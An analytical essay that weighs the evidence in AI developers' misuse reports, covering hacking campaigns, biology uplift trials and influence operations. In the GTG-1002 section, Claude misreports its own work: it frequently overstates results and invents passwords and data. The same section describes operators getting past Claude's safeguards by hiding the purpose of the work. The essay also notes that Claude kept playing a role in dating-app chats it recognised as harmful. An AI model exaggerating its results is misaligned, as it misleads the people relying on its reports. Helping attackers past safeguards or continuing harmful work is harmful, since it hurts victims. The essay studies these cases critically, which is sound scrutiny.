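The date probably matters too, since models improved and hackers adopted agents between the two reports. But it can't explain everything, because Anthropic described GTG-1002's largely automated attacks only a month after OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI's next large report, published in February 2026, doesn't show whether the company changed its mind about hacking, because its eight case studies cover scams, influence operations and what it calls "virtual targeting", but not malware. The report observes that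 threat actors typically combine AI with more traditional tools, but that doesn't show how much the AI helped them.

The choice of cases could explain much of the remaining difference. Flossman was talking about every case OpenAI had disrupted, while Anthropic chose its most notable and novel ones. If 95 of every 100 hackers saved a few hours and the other five ran campaigns that used to require a team, a company describing all 100 would emphasise small gains, while a company describing only the five would emphasise a transformation. A few striking cases are good evidence of what a lone hacker can now do, but we can learn little from them about how much most hackers gain.

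The answer also depends on the kind of misuse. In May 2026, Google reported that hackers were using AI on an "industrial scale", but that AI had not produced breakthrough capabilities for influence operations. Both findings come from the same report, so the difference can't come from the date or from one company being more cautious than another.

Different definitions therefore explain most of the apparent contradiction. To find out how much of the rest reflects a real change, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to apply the same test to random samples of hacking cases from the same months.

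### "Primarily clerical" help with bird flu

The avian influenza researcher had used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. After examining the researcher's exchanges with Claude in detail, Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and "primarily clerical". It considered this estimate consistent with what it knew about the models, which it says cannot do expert-level biology research.

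The exchanges are better evidence than the model's usual abilities, which give a reason to expect little uplift before reading any messages but don't show what happened in this case. That expectation is also hard to reconcile with an earlier controlled trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such trials and gives an uplift ratio of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for the stronger Opus 4. An experienced virologist may well gain less than the people in that trial did, but a model that raises people's scores by 70% can do more than clerical work.

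"Clerical" is also an odd word for some of the help Anthropic describes. Claude drew on the scientific literature to help design studies, interpret data and decide which experiments to prioritise. Most scientists would consider choosing the next experiment central to research. The word would be fair if Claude had only tidied up choices the researcher had already made. Anthropic could check this by counting how many ideas in the final plan first appeared in Claude's messages.

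Anthropic adds that its stronger models would have provided substantially more uplift. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to have safeguards on those models. But how much Claude added depends on what the researcher could have done without it. They would presumably still have had colleagues, journals and other companies' models, which suggests that the uplift was small. However, the researcher went to some trouble to hide their location and kept using Claude for weeks, so the help was probably worth having.

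"Limited" therefore seems a reasonable estimate, but the published evidence does not fully support "clerical". Both words describe how much Claude helped with the research, not how much it added to any harm, and the plan was at a very early stage. If Claude saved a month of work, it may have brought forward both a better warning system for natural outbreaks and knowledge that someone else could misuse.

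### A zero-day exploit without a log

A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. In May 2026, Google reported the first one it believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit allowed someone with a valid password to bypass the second login check on a popular system administration tool. Criminal groups planned to use it in a mass attack. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack.

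Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into a working attack. It based this on the script's code, which was full of explanations like those in programming lessons, had tidy textbook formatting, and included an invented severity score. The flaw was a contradiction in the software's logic, where a programmer had built in an exception to the login rule. Google argues that language models are good at finding such contradictions, while conventional scanning tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data.

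The invented score is strong evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script, since a criminal would have little reason to make up an official-looking rating for their own attack. It is much weaker evidence about who found the flaw, because a person could have found it by reading the code, then asked a model to write the script. The flaw is a logical error, which makes it more likely that AI found it, but human experts find such errors too. Google's published evidence therefore better supports high confidence that a model helped write the script than high confidence that a model found the flaw.

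Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini. If they used another company's service, that company might have a log showing whether the user or the model first described the flaw. Such a log would be the best available evidence of the model's contribution, though the criminals might still have found the flaw with a different model. If they used an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer has a log.

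A new capability also doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. Google may have stopped this exploit before anyone used it, while GTG-50029 broke into 14 organisations using mostly familiar methods.

### What controlled trials add

A randomised trial can supply the comparison that a log lacks. Researchers randomly assign people to groups and give only some groups a model. If the groups are large enough, they should be similar in other ways, so a difference in their results is probably due to the model.

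In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

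Five people in the internet group completed the three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four in the AI group (5.2%). Too few people succeeded in either group to show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a small hindrance to a large benefit.

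Results look very different when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models working alone often did better still, so some participants would have scored higher by submitting the model's answer unchanged. In the laboratory study, participants also had to handle living cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

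Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, came closer to measuring the uplift from a single model, because they compared the model with older versions of Claude as well as with the internet. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders counted the errors that would make the procedure fail.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
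|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Internet only | Success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at computers | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic | 28 biologists writing a procedure | Internet only; older Claude models | 4.3 critical errors out of 18 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |

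The groups in Anthropic's trial were small. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. This may be because the earlier group had four days instead of three to fit in the 16 hours. The Mythos Preview group averaged 2.3 fewer critical errors than the Opus 4.6 group, but only 1.3 fewer than the Opus 4.5 group.

None of these trials measured what a real threat actor would gain. The avian influenza researcher was not a novice and already worked in a credible institution. Hong and colleagues also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real actor would have to obtain, and switched off classifiers that a real actor might face. Real actors can work in teams, take longer than eight weeks and choose tools that suit them. A co-author of that trial wrote for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, that nobody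 yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effects outside the laboratory.

Even an accurate laboratory result wouldn't translate directly into an estimate of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The doubling is only their judgement, but an increase smaller than fivefold makes sense if laboratory skill is one of several obstacles to causing an outbreak.

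Hacking would be easier to test than biology, because researchers can copy a victim's network without endangering anyone. They could recruit people about as skilled as GTG-50029 and randomly assign them to use Claude, an open-weight model or no AI. The results would estimate how much AI helps and how much Claude in particular helps. But these estimates would be averages for the recruits, and the hacker might be unusually talented or persistent. The results might also be out of date by the time they appeared. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models during that time.

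## How do a company's interests shape what it discloses?

Outsiders learn about misuse mostly from the cases a developer chooses to publish, and the developer usually has something to gain or lose from that choice. Some of its motives are on record because it has stated or acted on them. Outsiders have to guess at the others, though their guesses are often sensible.

| Reason | Favours | What is on record | Status |
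|---|---|---|---|
| Helping defenders | Publishing | OpenAI and Anthropic both give this as an aim, and Anthropic publishes indicators of compromise | Stated and acted on |
| Public duty | Publishing | Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use | Stated |
| Influence on policy | Publishing | OpenAI filed its June 2026 report under "Global Affairs" and tied it to its mission of building "democratic AI" | Partly stated |
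| Pressure on rivals | Publishing | Anthropic took its distillation allegations to two US senators | Inferred from conduct |
| Selling security services | Publishing | Google and Microsoft publish threat research and also sell security products | Inferred from conduct |
| Reputation | Publishing | A company that reports misuse looks vigilant | Conjecture |
| Customer and victim privacy | Silence | Anthropic describes some hacking victims only as "an airline" or "an energy company" | Inferred from conduct |
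| Liability | Silence | Families sued OpenAI over a warning it had not passed on | Conjecture |
| Live investigations | Silence | A report could prompt suspects to destroy evidence | Conjecture |
| Teaching attackers | Silence | A detailed case study could show others what works | Conjecture |
| Embarrassment | Silence | A report can reveal that safeguards failed | Conjecture |

A company's stated motive for disclosing misuse can be true without being its only motive. When Anthropic lists the malware that a Russian espionage group used, the list helps defenders and also shows customers that Anthropic watches for hackers.

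The reasons for silence are harder to document, since a company that keeps an incident quiet rarely explains why. One reason may be legal risk. In the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, the victims' families and the British Columbia government are using what OpenAI knew in 2025 against the company, so a lawyer might advise another developer to say as little as possible about warnings it didn't act on. But companies do sometimes publish embarrassing facts. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that Claude had recognised the harm in some of the dating-app chats and stayed in character anyway.

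### OpenAI's report on data centres

OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese influence operations concerned an industry in which the company has a large stake. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, OpenAI is a lead partner in Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. The report calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" but doesn't mention OpenAI's own plans to build it.

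OpenAI traced the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts to what was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The users asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a power grid operator's capacity auction, in which power companies bid to have electricity available at times of high demand. The users took the facts from a legitimate regional newspaper and told ChatGPT to blame data centres and AI for rising prices, and to argue that ordinary households would pay. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the results on X, next to links to real news stories.

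The operators lied about who they were, but their claims about electricity prices may have been true. OpenAI called a different set of posts, which claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data, "entirely false", but it did not say this about the posts on electricity prices.

Data centres were only part of the team's work. The same accounts asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write personal attacks on him. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and encouraged a former Chinese police officer, now a YouTuber, to criticise American policy. OpenAI says the team mainly targeted Americans but doesn't say how many accounts or posts were involved, so readers can't tell how much of the team's output concerned data centres.

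The report gives only one Breakout Scale rating, a Category One at the end of its case study on the second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs". That campaign produced cartoons and comments criticising US tariffs and technology policy. The data-centre case study has no rating, but CyberScoop reported that OpenAI rated the campaigns "a 1 and 2". If so, the data-centre campaign was probably the 2, since OpenAI says the campaign's posts appeared on several platforms. Both ratings are low, and OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre campaign had meaningfully spread beyond its own activity.

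### Small effects and large claims

OpenAI wrote that the campaign mattered because it showed Chinese operators "testing narratives against AI infrastructure", even though it did not appear to have shifted public opinion. An unsuccessful operation can reveal what its operators want, but OpenAI had to infer their strategy from the requests and posts, which it could observe fairly directly.

One of the team's work reports, about Facebook, described trying out topics, formats and audiences to see what worked. This is evidence that the team experimented, but not that anyone in Beijing had told it to slow the construction of American data centres. A contractor paid to criticise the United States might choose electricity prices simply because Americans were already angry about them. OpenAI's name for the campaign, "Bandwagon", fits this explanation.

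OpenAI also compared the false posts about stolen ChatGPT data with Chinese campaigns in 2022 against companies that mine and process rare earths. Those campaigns are a reasonable precedent, since they also used fake accounts to attack private companies in an industry that China considered strategic. OpenAI added that the timing was "notable", because the posts followed a new US tariff announcement and a Communist Party meeting that made AI a priority. The timing is weak evidence, since such events are frequent enough that many campaigns would follow one by chance.

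The accounts that spread the data-theft story did not appear to have posted anything written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI included them in its threat report because they interacted with the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts. That connection is relevant, but this part of the report describes an attack on OpenAI's reputation more than misuse of its products.

OpenAI's choice of cases may matter more than its wording. Its February report ranged widely, but the June report had only two case studies, both about American technology policy. If a developer found 50 influence operations and described each accurately, but published a separate report only on the two that involve its own business, readers would still overestimate how much foreign propaganda concerns data centres.

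### Which claims came first?

Some political claims that people associate with OpenAI's report predate it. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, a copy of a 10 June NPR story, traces several to May. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, said opposition to data centres was partly "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who was investing in a huge data centre in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it, and NPR found that one had annual revenue of only about $200,000.

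In mid-May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, published a report blaming Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists for a campaign against AI. NPR found that the report offered little direct evidence. On 4 June, Republicans on a House committee asked the Trump administration to investigate, claiming "strong evidence" of foreign influence, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*.

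The AI industry was making the same argument. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (5 June 2026) reported that pro-AI groups blamed China but admitted they couldn't say precisely how many posts came from there. Some of their examples are unconvincing. One was from a user in Poland repeating a real prediction by the head of BlackRock, an American investment company. A foreign address doesn't show that an account works for the Chinese government or any other.

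Senator Tom Cotton's request for a federal investigation came on the same day as OpenAI's report, so it would be easy to assume that one caused the other. The Fox News story about his letter, by Nomani (2026), in *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*, has a time stamp of 7:31 a.m. in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) appeared at 4 p.m. Washington time. These times don't establish exactly when OpenAI released its report. (A separate page with only the data-centre case has the date 1 June, but says that the case first appeared in the June report.)

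The letter itself is better evidence. Cotton (2026) cites the Bitcoin Policy Institute and a 2023 New York Times article, and doesn't mention OpenAI. His staff might have known OpenAI's report was coming, but his argument didn't depend on it. The Washington Times (2026) covered the letter and the report in one article but correctly treated them as separate events.

OpenAI's report later became part of the political argument. On 21 July, six members of the House wrote to the Justice Department, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026). In their first footnote, they cite OpenAI to support the statement that recent reporting "raises questions" about how far foreign entities are shaping the debate, but they leave out OpenAI's finding that the campaign had not meaningfully spread. Zimmermann reports in *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links* (2026) that Fallon, one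 of the six, asked the department in December to investigate Chinese links to opposition against a $5 billion data centre in Maryland.

OpenAI gave a more credible source to people who already believed that China was behind the opposition. Two days after the report came out, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) predicted this in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*.

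### How people read the report

Several headlines went beyond what OpenAI had claimed. OpenAI had found no sign that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but SlashGear's headline was *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, and Hawkins (2026) was titled *Fake Chinese Accounts Are Reportedly Poisoning Americans' Stance On Data Centers*. Bloomberg's verb, "fuel", is more ambiguous because it can describe a very small contribution, but many readers would take it to mean that the accounts made a noticeable difference.

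Other journalists kept the caveats. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) said near the top that the campaigns did not appear effective. It also quoted OpenAI's Ben Nimmo telling reporters that the debate "existed already". It is therefore unfair to blame OpenAI for the worst headlines, although its language about national leadership probably made them more likely.

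Analysts who wanted tougher action against China used the report to support their case. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute that focuses on national security, called for sanctions on Chinese influence contractors, possibly tighter export controls, and government legal and diplomatic help for American companies that such operations target. FDD didn't mention that the campaign had attracted little engagement. That omission matters more for deciding whether to take local protests seriously than for deciding on sanctions, which can punish an attempt.

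Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, described China as an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate. He used OpenAI's findings to criticise Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who want to pause data centre construction. Near the end, he acknowledged that the campaign seemed to have had little effect. It is hard to see how both statements could be true of this campaign. The two politicians' arguments also aren't wrong just because a Chinese contractor made similar ones.

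Many researchers and journalists stressed that the opposition was real. Hindi reports in *Green* (2026) that Ben Green, who studies the social effects of technology at the University of Michigan, suggested that doubters go to a town hall meeting. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much," when asked about a coordinated Chinese effort. He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but he thought China had little need for them.

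The dates also suggest that domestic opposition came first. The accounts were active from late 2025 to early 2026, according to TechSpot. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) cites an estimate that in 2025 local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion. Much of that opposition must have happened before the accounts posted anything about data centres.

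Opposition grew afterwards. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites polls in which voters were evenly split on a nearby data centre in August 2025 and 71% were opposed by May 2026. American news coverage and rising electricity bills explain a national change of that size much better than posts that attracted so little engagement, so the rise is weak evidence that the campaign worked. Masley calls himself pro-market and says he values economic growth, so he has no obvious reason to defend the protesters.

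*All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), a report from Alethea, which sells security services, says that foreign governments "did not create this grievance". But it also warns that companies with controversial building projects should assume they are already targets, and those companies are potential customers for Alethea's monitoring. The evidence is less dramatic than the warning, with about 700 mentions in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media over six months, or roughly four a day. One of the report's main examples of a covert operation was a set of invented stories about a data centre in Armenia, which is little evidence about opposition in the United States.

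### X finds 200 accounts

In late August, the social media company X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. Only about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. Axios covered the announcement in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), but the article contradicts its headline by describing domestic opposition to data centres as "very real". Axios also noted that Elon Musk, who owns X, needs data centres for his AI businesses.

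DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, thinks some of these accounts belonged to the network OpenAI had described in June. If she is right, X's announcement is useful confirmation that the network existed, because X can see login patterns that OpenAI can't. But counting the two announcements as two separate Chinese campaigns would be a mistake.

DiResta also pointed out that X didn't say how much engagement the 200 accounts had received, or whether data centres were their main subject or one theme in a large spam operation. She writes that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and 200,000 accounts are evidence only of effort. She reports that Linvill reconstructed some of the activity himself and found essentially no audience.

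### Why were Anthropic's strongest models missing?

Anthropic said in its September 2026 report that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This statement suits the company because readers might conclude that these models are safe to sell to a wide public.

The report covers only selected cases, so the absence of Fable and Mythos from them doesn't show that nobody misused those models. Anthropic's finding of no malicious hacking on either model is slightly stronger evidence. Anthropic mentions the models' safeguards right beside this finding, which suggests that the safeguards explain it, but several other explanations also fit.

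| Explanation | Evidence that fits | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Better safeguards | Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable and gave up because of them | Blocked attempts on each model |
| Restricted access | Only vetted users could use Mythos | Failed attempts to get access under a false identity |
| Less use | Fable was available for only the last 12 weeks or so of a nine-month period | Each model's share of traffic |
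| Missed misuse | The bird flu researcher used weaker models for weeks before Anthropic noticed | Outside tips and planted test cases |
| Rerouting | Fable passes some biology queries to a weaker model | Whether Anthropic counts the model the user chose or the one that answered |

Less use could explain a good deal. Suppose the report had 30 cases spread evenly over nine months, and Fable and Mythos handled 20% of Claude's traffic during the last 12 weeks. They would then have handled about 6% of the traffic over the whole period. If threat actors chose models in the same proportions as everyone else, the chance that none of the 30 cases would involve Fable or Mythos is

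(1 − 0.06)³⁰ ≈ 16%.

An absence with a 16% chance of happening anyway would be only weak evidence that the safeguards worked. If the two models had instead handled 60% of recent traffic, or 18% overall, that chance would fall to about 0.3%, and low use would almost certainly not explain the absence. Anthropic knows the models' real share of traffic, and publishing it would make the statement much more informative.

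Investigations also take time. If finding and closing a typical operation takes two months, the report would include few operations that began after June, whichever model they used.

Restricted access helps explain why Mythos was absent, since such restrictions kept at least one persistent criminal, GTG-50020, from using an unreleased Claude model. But it doesn't explain why Fable was also absent, because anyone could sign up for Fable.

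Some misuse may go undetected. The 30-day retention rule should make misuse easier to find on these models than on others, but attackers skilled enough to get past the strongest safeguards may also be good at avoiding detection.

Rerouting is the least obvious explanation. If a scientist asks Fable a biology question and a weaker model, such as Opus, answers it, Anthropic could reasonably record the answer as the weaker model's work. Someone who had tried to misuse Fable might then appear in the report as a user of Opus. There is no sign that this happened in the published cases, but a company that states which models were "involved" should explain how it counts rerouted requests.

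The explanations can also be true together. If the stronger models' classifiers led the bird flu researcher to use weaker models, as Anthropic believes, the safeguards worked but the researcher got help anyway. Fable and Mythos could have a perfect record while the total amount of misuse stayed about the same.

### What an interest does to evidence

A company's interest in a conclusion makes its claims weaker evidence for that conclusion, but doesn't make the conclusion false. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the company would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false.

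Suppose a neutral investigator would announce a foreign campaign 90% of the time if it existed and 5% of the time if it didn't. The announcement is then 18 times as likely if the campaign exists, so it would turn even odds into 18 to one. If a company with a stake would also announce a real campaign 90% of the time, but a non-existent one 30% of the time, its announcement is only three times as likely if the campaign exists. A reader who began at even odds should still be 75% confident that it does. If an independent source then provides evidence that is six times as likely if the campaign exists, the odds rise to 18 to one.

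A company's interests affect some of its claims much more than others. OpenAI would probably describe data centres as vital to American leadership whatever it had found in its logs, so that description is almost no evidence about China. Inventing the matching posts on X would be far riskier, because X could check them against its own records and expose the company.

OpenAI's caveats deserve the same scrutiny. One reason to trust them is that a company that wanted to blame China for the protests would have preferred a successful campaign. But OpenAI also has a reason to report that a serious threat achieved nothing, since few companies would want to announce that their product had helped a foreign government sway American voters. Linvill's work is better evidence that the campaign failed than X's announcement is, because he looked at the audience himself and has no stake in data centres.

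The same standard applies to the critics. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace told Axios that corporations blame "outside agitators" to dodge criticism. As an environmental group, Greenpeace has its own reasons to defend the protests, but he could still be right. His remark explains why the industry would welcome evidence of Chinese interference. Establishing whether the interference happened, and whether it worked, requires evidence about the accounts and their audiences.

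## Can outsiders check what a developer reports?

X could check OpenAI's account of the data-centre campaign because the posts had appeared on its own service. Hacking usually leaves much less public evidence. Victims tend to stay silent, attackers conceal which computers they use, and the developer may have the only record of what its model did. So when Anthropic described a large espionage campaign in November 2025, security researchers had to decide how much of its account to believe without seeing the evidence.

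### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, which Anthropic considers a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built software that ran many copies of Claude Code at once, and evaded Claude's safeguards by hiding the purpose of the work. Claude then scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it and banning accounts.

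Anthropic gave several figures for the campaign, and its logs support some of them much better than others.

| Figure | How logs could establish it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 targets | Operators entered each target, and Claude's commands contained the targets' addresses | One organisation may have many systems |
| A "handful" of successful intrusions | Replies from the targets' computers, such as the contents of a database | Claude sometimes reported successes that never happened |
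| AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | The number and timing of requests, compared with the operators' instructions | The answer depends on the unit of work |
| Four to six important human decisions per target | Points where Claude stopped and waited for approval | Operators may have made other decisions elsewhere |
| The work of a ten-person team | Logs show the work done, but not how long people would have taken | The estimate needs a comparison with human hackers |

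The number of targets is probably the most reliable figure, but other writers soon changed what it described. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had said most of the attempts failed. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* referred to about 30 US targets. But Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, had told Congress at a hearing in December 2025 that the targets were foreign governments and global companies (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Some of those companies may be American, but Anthropic has not named them.

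Counting successful intrusions takes more care, because Claude often exaggerated. It claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. An investigator who counted Claude's claims of success in the logs would therefore have overestimated the number of intrusions. The replies from the targets' computers are better evidence, because the logs should show whether a server rejected a password that Claude said worked.

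Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions, but it doesn't explain how, and it names no victim who could confirm one. It writes in the full report that Claude "frequently" overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, but it mentions only occasional errors in a shorter post with the same title. Neither version gives an error rate, so outsiders can't tell what share of Claude's results the operators had to discard.

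Investigators who rely on the logs could also count too few victims. Anthropic found signs that the operators passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. If those teams didn't use Claude, Anthropic would have no record of what they did.

### What did AI do 80 to 90% of?

Anthropic has described this percentage in several ways, which could give very different numbers. In the full report it is the share of tactical work, and in the shorter post it is the share of the whole campaign. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was the share of campaign tasks, and also that it was the share of work that had previously required people.

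The full report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on review. Measured by time, Claude did 86% to 99% of the work in both examples. Its share would be close to 100% if measured by number of actions, since it made thousands of requests while the operators made only a few important decisions for each target.

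All of these measures leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. For example, if people spent 200 hours building the framework and Claude then did 85 of the 100 hours of work during the attacks, Claude would have done 85% of the work during the attacks but 28% of the work on the whole project.

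The percentage also measures all activity, whether or not it was useful. If Claude invented a password and spent an hour trying it on different computers, that hour would raise the AI's share of the work without helping the attackers.

Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. Several requests per second is good evidence that software sent them, since nobody types that fast. It is weaker evidence that Claude made the decisions, because an ordinary script can send requests just as quickly. Anthropic first claimed "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

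Anthropic also noted that Claude received much more data than it wrote, and took this to confirm that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people. But someone who pastes in a long document and asks for a one-page summary produces the same pattern.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Critics most often complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. The Stack also pointed out that Anthropic didn't name any of the public hacking tools the group had used. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained nothing defenders could act on. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some people called the report "made up", and Anthropic did not answer the site's requests for technical information.

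Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Graham later said under oath that the recipients included other AI developers. Sharing the indicators is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic had done nothing for defenders, but it doesn't help outsiders check whether the report is accurate, because none of the recipients has to say what it found.

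Critics also wanted to know why Anthropic blamed China. The full report gave no reasons. Klein then told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and were inactive on a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks and used a sophisticated private network to hide their location.

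The working hours are only modest evidence, because other places share China's time zone and the campaign was short. Anthropic detected it within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and then spent ten days closing it down, so it could have spanned very few holidays. Claude also did most of the work, so investigators had to infer lunch breaks from a limited number of human instructions. If the operators made four to six important decisions for each of 30 targets, they made at most about 180, though they probably typed other things too.

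The infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details. Klein said he couldn't reveal everything that pointed to China. That is reasonable, since a group that learns how investigators recognised it can change its methods. But it means readers have to take Anthropic's "high confidence" largely on trust.

Some critics thought a Chinese state group would never have used Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said such a group would more likely build its own system, and suggested that these hackers wanted to be noticed. Their efforts to hide count against that suggestion. Anthropic has since reported several more Claude users with links to the Chinese, Russian and Iranian states. Most of that evidence also comes from Anthropic, but Microsoft observed the Russian hotel campaign separately.

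There were two separate doubts about autonomy. One was that AI agents were too unreliable to do what Anthropic described. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that getting such tools to work reliably was still a major challenge, and suggested that Claude's false claims might explain why so few attacks succeeded. Later evidence has largely settled this question. At the December hearing, the investor and former Twitter security chief Michael Coates cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent beat nine of ten participants in a test on a live network. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of hacker it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. Outsiders can also test what agents can do without asking Anthropic, because anyone can now download an attack framework such as PentAGI, which provides much of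 the same tooling.

The other doubt was about how much people had contributed to this campaign. Klein conceded that the operation was not fully automatic, and that people reviewed Claude's results before it went from scanning a target to testing its defences. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, and how reliable Claude's results were. Anthropic would have to publish examples of the prompts, the failures and the human corrections to answer her. Later agents could run an attack alone, but that doesn't show how much help Claude needed in this campaign.

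Finally, some critics suspected that Anthropic's motive was marketing or politics. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released such models itself, so he had an interest as well, and he made the accusation without identifying any incorrect figure. If Anthropic had only wanted to advertise Claude's abilities, it would have had little reason to report that Claude kept misleading its operators and that most of the attacks failed.

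The campaign now has an entry in the MITRE ATT&CK database. The entry lists the techniques Claude used, such as scanning for flaws and creating a hidden account, and describes the group as "a likely China nexus espionage actor". It makes the case easier to compare with others, but it contains no indicators. Every technique in it cites the same source, so the entry probably repeats Anthropic's report rather than independently confirming it.

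### What indicators can test

An indicator lets organisations check whether the same attackers targeted them. If Anthropic had published the address of a server that GTG-1002 used, any company could have searched its records for connections to that server. Murray contrasts Anthropic's report with an advisory on Chinese espionage in which CISA and its foreign partners published detailed indicators. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations, so the known victims presumably heard from it directly. Public indicators might have revealed other victims, including any that the group attacked without Claude.

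An indicator is less useful when many innocent people would produce the same trace. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on public tools that legitimate security testers also use. Suppose 100,000 companies search for the fingerprint of one such tool, and all 30 real targets find it. If one in 1,000 of the other companies also finds it because of routine testing, there will be about 100 false matches and 30 true ones. The address of a server that only the attackers used would give far fewer false matches, but it would miss later attacks if they moved to another server.

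Beaumont argued that existing security products would probably catch the group's tools anyway. If he was right, fingerprints of those tools would have added little protection, but they would still have let researchers check part of Anthropic's account.

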